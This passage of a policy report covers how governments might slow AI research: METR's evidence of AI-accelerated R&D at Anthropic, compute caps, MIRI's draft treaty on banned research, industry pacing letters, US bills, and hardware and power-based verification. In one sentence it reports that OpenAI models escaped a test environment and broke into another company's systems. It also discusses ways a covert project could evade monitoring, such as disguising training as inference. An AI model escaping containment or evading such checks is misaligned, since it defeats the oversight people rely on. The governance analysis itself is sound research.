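The best evidence on automation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

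The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the finding fits poorly with any model in which progress simply follows compute, and with the idea that a bottleneck is close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

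Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's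 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index. But both statements could be true if AI assistance kept the index on trend by making up for ideas getting harder to find.

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI had sped up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

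Their update also weakens the estimate of a sixfold slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of the AI Futures Model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. If the model understated how much AI labour contributes to research, it may have overstated how much research depends on experiments, in which case a cut in compute would slow progress by less than sixfold. The formula would still hold, but with a lower value of a.

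### A cap and tax on research compute

If research depends heavily on compute, governments can slow it by limiting compute, without deciding which ideas to forbid. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would apply, with a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Companies could earn a higher allowance by showing that they could manage faster progress safely.

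Calero prefers a cap on research compute to a temporary pause on training, because when a pause ends, developers can use all the gains in chips and algorithms that built up during it. In a long pause, governments would eventually have to let capabilities rise or restrict the inputs themselves, and Calero expects restrictions on what companies and academics may research to have large downsides. A cap slows the build-up itself, and regulators can tighten or relax it as evidence comes in.

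The slowdown formula gives a rough idea of how strict the cap would have to be. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, halving research compute slows progress by a factor of 1.7, about enough to cancel the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic. Cancelling an eightfold speed-up would take a sixteenfold cut in compute, and cancelling a 32-fold speed-up would take about a hundredfold cut, reductions that a modest tax is unlikely to achieve.

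Enforcement would also be harder than for a training threshold, because research compute is spread over many small jobs. Calero would rely on companies' internal records and check them by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total a company owns. A dishonest company could label experiments as customer use, or split into several entities, each with its own cap. It is unclear how to count machine-generated data and AI agents used within the company, though Calero would include anything that benefits research.

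Caps on individual companies have a more basic weakness as a way to slow the whole field. They restrict only the leaders, and everyone else can catch up using published results. Calero concedes that a cap on the whole field might be necessary, but is unsure whether a slowdown is desirable. The proposal is also designed for an industry that cooperates with its regulator, whereas a halt has to deal with people who don't report their chips.

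### Small covert projects

These models are of little use for predicting how fast a team with 16 H100s would progress. The team would have 62,500 times less compute than a laboratory with a million H100s. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the formula implies that it would progress about 4,000 times more slowly. But if labour replaces compute as easily as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, and the team had the laboratory's entire staff, its research effort would be about a third of the laboratory's. Nobody has data that would narrow this range, because the estimates come from leading companies in years when their compute was growing.

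The formula also assumes that each project makes all its own discoveries. A covert project can copy or steal most of its methods, so the rate at which its methods improve depends mainly on research elsewhere. A compute limit helps to the extent that it slows that research. If lawful laboratories keep a tenth of their chips and continue to publish, the covert project benefits from their work almost as much as they do.

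A smooth growth curve also cannot represent a single large discovery. The models average over thousands of experiments, most aimed at small gains, and give the expected pace of a whole field. A team that needs one idea as good as the transformer might find it in a month or never. A tenfold cut in the world's research compute would make such a discovery less likely in any given year, but no easier for an inspector to detect.

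## Treaty drafts and policy proposals: what a restriction on research would cover

A limit on compute slows research, but it can't prevent a small team from making one large discovery. Governments that want to prevent this have to forbid some research and define what they are forbidding. The most detailed attempt to do so is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Article IV covers training runs, Article VIII covers restricted research, and Article IX covers enforcement of the research rules.

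### A list of permitted methods

Article IV mainly limits compute, but it also controls methods. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical body maintains.

| Training run | Rule for the run | Rule for the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | No whitelist, but Article VIII applies |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | Whitelisted techniques only |
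| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless the technical body makes an exception | Whitelisted techniques only |
| Post-training over 10^23 FLOP, including further training of older models | Banned | Whitelisted techniques only, if the technical body makes an exception |

A whitelist of permitted methods forbids everything not on it, so officials don't have to foresee dangerous ideas, which is the hardest part of writing a research ban. They could fill the list with methods that were public when the agreement began, and a covert project would then learn nothing new from it.

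The whitelist applies only to fairly large training runs, and most research happens below that scale. The experiments that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the whitelist's threshold. Half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than a tenth of the threshold.

### Four categories of restricted research

For smaller experiments, the agreement relies on Article VIII, which restricts four kinds of research:

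- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop such systems;
- distributed training methods that would let someone develop a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds;
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components;
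- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two hardware categories protect the monitoring of chips. New manufacturing methods could create an untracked supply, and a data centre with more efficient chips is easier to hide because it draws less power. The wording is also stricter for hardware than for software, since it covers even small advances in chip manufacture but only training methods that bring a large gain.

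Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. The restrictions can extend beyond machine learning. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms as fields that officials might add if work in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

### Who decides what is banned

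Under Article VIII, a Research Controls division with a representative from every member country would classify all restricted research as either banned or controlled. Governments would have to prevent banned research, but would only monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review. The commentary treats better training algorithms and chip designs as banned, but the article contains no criteria for choosing between the two classes.

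The draft would also bar governments from helping with banned research anywhere. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply controlled tools or chips for it. The list is long because a project can cross borders. If a company in one country hired someone in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

Article VIII makes no exception to this duty for knowledge that was public before the agreement, so a university could not be sure which parts of its machine learning course were still legal. The duty also covers only banned research, so a scientist could apparently publish a controlled result unless national law prevented it.

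The Research Controls division could redraw the boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This process is quick enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but if an American or Chinese laboratory found a promising new method, its government could use its veto to let the ban lapse.

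### What national agencies would do

Under Article IX, each country would assign an agency to get to know researchers in neighbouring fields and explain the restrictions to them. The agency would also punish violations severely enough to deter others, and run a secure system for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident. Article IX sets no scale of penalties, although the commentary suggests that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

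The reporting system could spread the discoveries it is meant to contain. Each agency would have to share its reports with the Research Controls division, and Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If a Canadian student accidentally discovered a way to train a dangerous model with very little compute, the two governments best able to exploit it would soon know about it. That might be acceptable if inspectors were watching both countries closely, but Canada would still have a reason to delay the report.

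### Four test cases

An attention kernel is the low-level program that carries out a transformer's attention step on a chip. A faster one, like FlashAttention, doesn't reduce the FLOP needed to train a model, but it lets an unmonitored cluster perform more FLOP each day. It therefore reduces "computational resources" if the phrase means chip time but not if it means operations, and the draft doesn't define the phrase.

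Most kernels would probably be legal because their gains aren't dramatic. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their peak speed, so perfect software could at most double the output they expect from a small cluster. A kernel written to run existing chatbots isn't a training method, but someone might adapt it for training. Officials would have to decide whether that possibility justified restricting it.

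The draft may not cover a better data filter. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes selecting and generating training data, so the drafters evidently had data in mind. But Article VIII doesn't use that phrase. It refers to methods for "training general-purpose AI systems", and the commentary on it discusses algorithms but not data. A company that sold filtered text could argue that the article doesn't apply to it because it doesn't train AI systems.

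The company could also argue that its filter brought only a modest gain. In the small experiment on data and model recipes, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and any one filter would account for only part of that. This gap is serious because data may explain much of past progress. Using the defined phrase in Article VIII would close most of it. However, the definition excludes prompting and other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, although the commentary's aims also include restricting better algorithms for running models.

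**An interpretability result that also improves training** Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, often to make AI safer. Suppose a team studying how models store facts discovers a change that lets models learn as much from a tenth of the text. Article VIII restricts research based on what it would achieve, whatever its purpose, so a saving that large would fairly clearly fall under restricted training methods.

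The project was presumably legal until the result appeared, and the team could then report it as an accidental discovery. Officials would still have to decide whether the team could continue, and whether it could publish the part that explains how models store facts. They might also start to treat interpretability as a neighbouring field and track everyone in it.

Suppose engineers invent a new network design for reading hospital scans. Article VIII encourages applications such as medical diagnosis, and the technical body could even allow a medical training run above 10^24 FLOP. But if the design worked equally well on language, the research would advance general capabilities and lose its exemption. The engineers might never find out, because they would have no reason to test it on language, and an official reading their proposal would have to guess whether it would work there.

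An official applying Article VIII in 2017 might well have guessed wrongly that the transformer was a specialised application, because its inventors tested it mainly on translation.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Whether a restriction covers these cases often depends on the size of the gain. Article VIII restricts training methods that bring large gains, but according to its commentary, a ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.

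The difference could decide whether the ban works. Six improvements of 20% each, none of them dramatic, give a threefold gain if they multiply, which is the draft's estimate of a year's progress. If officials followed the article's wording, they would stop only the occasional large advance that they recognised in time, and much of the steady progress could continue. If they followed the commentary, they would restrict a large part of machine learning research, including many academic projects that would never affect a frontier model.

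Officials would also have to judge research before anyone knew the result. Small tests wouldn't always help, because some advances, such as the Chinchilla correction, bring almost no gain until training runs are much larger.

Precise rules could also help a covert project. National agencies would have to explain the restrictions to researchers, and a detailed list of banned ideas would show the project which ones experts considered most promising. A vague list would reveal less, but it would deter researchers from harmless work.

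It might be easier to ban particular activities than particular results. A rule could, for example, forbid training a series of language models of increasing size to compare methods. Researchers would know whether they were doing that, and officials wouldn't have to predict what the research would find. The rule would miss ideas that someone worked out on paper or tested on image models, so it would slow research without stopping it.

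### Objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues defend the ban as necessary for a halt. This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that a halt is worth the loss of scientific freedom. To justify that loss, they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

Critics reject that starting point. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) dismisses predictions of extinction and of mass job losses as equally extreme, citing US unemployment of only 4.3%. Current unemployment is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Still, someone who puts the risk far below 10% has little reason to accept a ban. Even someone who accepts the 10% figure might prefer to start with a compute limit, which should stay effective for several years if the slower estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

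Under the draft, people could still use existing AI models, and researchers could still build specialised ones. The world would lose whatever better general models might have contributed, such as faster economic growth or new treatments for disease. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss but don't estimate it. The exemption for narrow applications would reduce it, though probably by less than they hope, because specialised systems often use methods from general research.

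**Harm to safety research.** A ban could also obstruct the safety research that a halt is meant to make time for. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, and their plan reserves a stage for such research. But Article VIII has no exemption for it. Article IV lists safety evaluations among the training runs that could get special permission, but these evaluations test models and don't make them safer.

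Safety research and capability research are hard to separate. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots far more useful, so an official applying Article VIII might have restricted it. During a halt, researchers would have to work mostly on older models, and their results might not carry over to stronger ones.

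*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, makes a good argument on the other side. It argues that safety research takes time, and that more of it won't help if developers build each generation of AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. The essay also puts great weight on AI systems doing alignment research. The draft would allow some of this, since existing models could keep running, but it would prohibit building better ones for the purpose.

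If alignment is as hard as Scher and colleagues believe, the extra time would probably be worth more than the lost experiments. Scher and colleagues could reduce the loss by classifying safety research as controlled by default, so that it could continue under monitoring.

An authoritarian government could abuse an agency that tracks scientists and punishes them for forbidden research, especially if officials could quickly broaden what is forbidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

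That comparison is too favourable to the ban. It assumes someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, which the same authors think developers are not on course to do. It also compares the ban with having no agreement, when the obvious alternative is an agreement to monitor chips without restricting research.

The authors recommend narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, but the articles on research contain few protections for individuals. A researcher could ask the Research Controls division to clarify or move a boundary, but could not appeal to an independent body. The researcher's own government could sit in when foreign inspectors interview the researcher, but this would not protect the researcher from that government. The draft does protect whistleblowers.

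Restrictions on research could also concentrate power in companies. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier AI research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. Howard would prefer that the leading laboratory abstain and everyone else have access. A treaty that exempted one trusted laboratory would raise the same problem.

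**Political will.** When they wrote the draft, Scher and colleagues thought that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it. They proposed building up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information and leaving negotiations over research until the third stage. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis or a surge of public support suddenly produces it.

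Support for some kind of limit has grown. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. But the statement doesn't specify what research would have to stop and is much easier to sign than Article VIII, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a research ban.

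### Calls to pace AI development

In 2026 several leading AI companies began to support a milder idea. On 4 June, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. According to Quartz (2026), they wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code.

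Anthropic's call for a pause in "development" gave few details and did not specify whether the pause would cover research or compute. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. Anthropic also planned to convene talks with policymakers, researchers and other companies, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

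Nearly eight weeks later, on 28 July, 1,224 employees of competing AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The letter's single request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the request in full.

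Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they made up only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of the signatories don't want a pause now. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger.

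Like Anthropic's call, the letter restricts neither research nor compute. But the phrase "automated AI development" suggests a different kind of restriction from the one in Article VIII. Governments could limit how much AI research AI systems do, whatever its subject. That limit would be easier to define than a list of dangerous ideas and might prevent the fastest acceleration, but it would not restrict a human researcher with a good idea and a small cluster.

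People also disagree about what pacing means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. Governments could do that by limiting chips, research or both.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more users, developing new applications, or making further automation safer.

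This proposal would use incentives to restrict only certain research activities, and only after a threshold had been crossed. It would redirect compute without capping the total. Under IFP's version of pacing, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme by Alaga and Schuett, also had a trigger. Developers would have paused certain research and development whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. IFP's trigger depends instead on how companies do research.

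A conditional rule lets people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do if it appears. But IFP hasn't set the thresholds, and leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the capabilities researchers are pursuing. Moving staff to safety research would also raise the same problem as the interpretability result, since some of their work might speed up AI development.

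Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations for a possible restriction on research. They include at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, a consortium to develop verification technology, and a data centre whose activities inspectors could fully verify. The institute also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would restrict compute abroad. These measures would be useful even to a government that never restricted research.

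### Bills in the US Congress

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on the speed of AI progress. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it in November 2026. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

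According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed would go further and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

A limit on capability growth does not directly restrict research or compute. A company could comply by training smaller models or running fewer experiments. It could also continue its research and keep the new methods in reserve. These methods would build up, and the company could use them all when the limit ended, or a spy could steal them. That would be a serious weakness in a lasting halt, but it matters less in a temporary slowdown, because the government would mainly want time to prepare for the next models.

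The other two main bills cover the release of models. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. Both would let the government block dangerous models, as the SAFE AI Act would, but neither sets a limit on research or compute.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, also dealt with release. It would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic then promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

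A limit on releasing models does little to slow automated AI research, because a company can use its best model to develop the next one without releasing it.

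## Physical traces: what chips, power and workloads can reveal about research

A ban on research works only if someone can find out when researchers break it. Because governments would rather not rely on what people tell them, much of the work on verification focuses on physical signatures, which are measurable traces, such as power use or a concentration of chips, that reveal an activity to an outsider. Large training runs leave obvious traces, but most of the research that leads up to them does not.

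### From an idea to a finished model

A team secretly developing a banned training method has to think of the idea, write the code, test the method on small models, confirm that it works on larger ones, and train a full-sized model. The table gives rough figures for each stage, based on the chip speeds and 2025 prices in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

| Stage | Chips | Electricity, all of it ending as heat | Network traffic | Purchases |
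|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | None, unless an AI system helps | None | None, or messages to an AI company | None |
| Coding | A laptop, plus chips for any AI assistant | Negligible at the team's own site | Requests to an AI company | A laptop, perhaps a subscription |
| Small experiments | 8 H100s | 10 kW | Stays inside one server | $250,000 |
| Validation at scale (10^23 FLOP) | 100 H100s for 12 days | 120 kW | Between servers in one room | $3 million |
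| Full training run (10^26 FLOP) | 100,000 H100s for 12 days | 120 MW | Very heavy, across a whole data centre | $3 billion |

An H100 draws 700 W by itself. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 of them draws about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. They compare this to the power used by 5,500 American homes, so each chip in the data centre accounts for about as much power as one home.

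A person thinking leaves no physical trace, but if the team asks an AI system for ideas or code, chips somewhere have to run it. If the system belongs to an AI company, the requests cross the internet and the company can record them. If the team runs an open model on its own server, the requests stay in the building and only the server's heat leaves it.

One server with eight H100s is enough for the experiments behind about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and ordinary air conditioning can remove its heat. The best evidence is the sales record, but it shows only who bought the chips. Universities and small companies have good reasons to own eight H100s, and the draft agreement would let them.

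Validation, such as the large test of the Muon optimiser, takes more hardware or more time. Only the full training run needs substations and transmission lines visible in satellite images. By then, the researchers have already made their discovery and are using it.

### How large a cluster outsiders can find

In their notes on Article V, which would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table combines their judgements with the power figure above and their estimates of how long each cluster would take to complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP.

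| H100-equivalents | Power | Ordinary sites that look similar | Can inspectors find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Large data centres, cryptocurrency mines | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Hospitals, hotels | Uncertain | 12 days |
| 100 | 120 kW | Mid-sized commercial buildings | Difficult below this size | 4 months |
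| 16 | 19 kW | About 18 homes | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in 12 days. The draft's timetable seems to allow for this. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need for a prohibited run. The timetable would not prevent a run on a cluster that nobody declares or finds.

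Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that facilities with fewer than 10,000 chips are harder to detect mainly because of their cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

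Electricity records have the same limitation. Data centres, unlike most offices, use steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and buildings full of refrigerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other commercial customers use about that much power.

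The evidence for a detection limit near 10,000 chips is thin, since it comes from one analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Such a site's power supply would not necessarily reveal it. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.

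Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. If that continued for five years, a cluster of the same computing speed would need only a tenth of the electricity, and one that now draws as much power as a large data centre would draw about as much as a hospital.

For small clusters, tracking chips makes more sense than looking for buildings. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to international inspectors for clusters as small as 16 chips, but satellites as of no use for clusters of 100. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

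The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work will trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill 62,500 clusters of 16. Many of them are probably doing ordinary commercial work. Most AI chips also stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose value if its owners couldn't replace it. But trust would probably be lowest during those first few years of a halt.

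### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The draft agreement would let declared data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish running those models from training new ones.

One method restricts training by limiting the bandwidth between chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the parameters. Running a chatbot takes far less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading the operator's code. The slow connections might also rule out some permitted work, such as generating video.

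Pods would obstruct a frontier training run but little research. On the draft's assumptions, 128 H100s need a little over two hours to perform 10^21 FLOP, the median for the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. A single pod could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in three months.

A chip's power use can also reveal what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier using these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training stands out mainly because power use dips while the chip updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed.

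An operator can falsify readings from the chip's own software, but can fool an inspector's probe only by changing the computation itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried several ways of disguising training as inference. Each slowed training by more than a quarter, and detectors prepared for disguises still caught most of the disguised training. A determined state might accept the slowdown and look for better disguises. The results also come from a single chip, and an error rate of 3% could mean many false alarms in a large data centre.

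*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to the electricity use of a whole site. It models the site mathematically as running one dominant job, either training or inference, alongside smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. Research experiments would normally be among the smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is inference.

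### Why a banned experiment can look like permitted work

Even a perfect detector of training runs would not reveal which runs were banned research. For example, two runs on identical servers could train small language models of the same size, one on ordinary web text for a permitted customer-service tool and the other on text selected by a banned filter. Both runs would do the same number of multiplications, move the same amount of data through memory and draw the same power, differing only in the words in their training data.

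A new learning-rate schedule would be almost as hard to notice, since it changes the numbers in the calculation but hardly affects how much arithmetic the chip does. Other methods do change the physical pattern. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, may send more data between chips. But an inspector who noticed an unfamiliar pattern couldn't tell whether the method was banned, permitted or just badly programmed. Research into better ways of using a finished model involves no training.

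The timing of jobs might reveal research. Researchers comparing methods often train a series of models of increasing size, while a company with a settled product has less reason to. But engineers also make many short runs to tune permitted models, so such a pattern could justify a closer look but not an accusation.

A broader ban on all new training on declared chips would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference. Scher makes this point, but expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce by classifying what chips do. Governments would have to either give up the draft's exemption for small training runs or accept that power meters can't enforce the research rules.

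Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, in which inspectors briefly read the code of an approved job, record its power use, and later check that the pattern hasn't changed. This suits a company that runs the same chatbot every day, but it would be impractical for a laboratory whose permitted experiments change every week.

Measurement error can also conceal small experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to thousands of chips running for months, partly because sampling and approximate measurements may not distinguish small violations from noise. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the computing in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the remaining 1% would equal 100 chips running all year, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the compute used in the published experiments for all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

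### Checks on what the chips compute

Inspectors would usually need to know the content of the work to identify a banned method. They could have the operator declare each job and supply enough information to repeat it, then re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was accurate. Inspectors could also use the data centre to answer specific questions, such as which network design a job used, without learning anything else. They could then compare the declared methods with the rules, but would still have to decide which methods are banned.

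Re-running declared jobs requires access to code and models, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Each country would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips in the trusted data centre. The method checks only declared jobs, so inspectors would need power or network measurements to establish that nothing else was running.

Screening inference deals with the thinking and coding stages. Software would examine requests to an AI system, the tools it uses and its answers, and flag anything that looked like restricted research. AI companies already screen for some dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every request would be very hard.

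A careful user could also disguise the work. A request to speed up a matrix calculation might come from a climate scientist or from someone designing a banned training method. Software that flagged every such request would obstruct much ordinary programming, but if it flagged only explicit plans for AI research, a team could divide its project into harmless-looking pieces.

Inspectors could instead limit which models the chips may run. Scher prefers a list of approved models to a list of forbidden ones because nobody can reliably show what a model cannot do. Developers might make a model eligible by removing its knowledge of AI research or training it to refuse such work, but neither method is robust yet. Chips would also need a trustworthy way to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

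As models improved, the approved list would have to exclude more of the useful ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by much. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 make that view harder to maintain. A strict list might now have to exclude many of the best coding models, losing some of the benefits that the draft agreement is meant to preserve.

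### How ready the methods were in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, no technical check was ready for use against a state determined to cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special-purpose verification hardware and build a data centre that all sides could verify. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around both the security features in chips and external monitoring devices until research made substantial progress. Precise monitoring might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

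Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, and two to five years to put new chips with built-in protections into wide use. Limits on bandwidth could come sooner, because they need only small changes to existing equipment.

Progress by 2026 was modest. Gargiulo and Kulp had measurements from one actual chip. Scher still listed most checks on chip use as needing significant development, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the most flexible kind of protected hardware as at an early design stage. Even if the five years of serious effort had begun in 2025, they would end in 2030, and the AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

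Inspectors already have one effective way to stop research on declared chips, which is to switch the chips off. Article VII of the draft agreement would require this wherever inspectors couldn't otherwise rule out prohibited work, but it would also stop everything else the chips were being used for.

### Secret data centres and automated research

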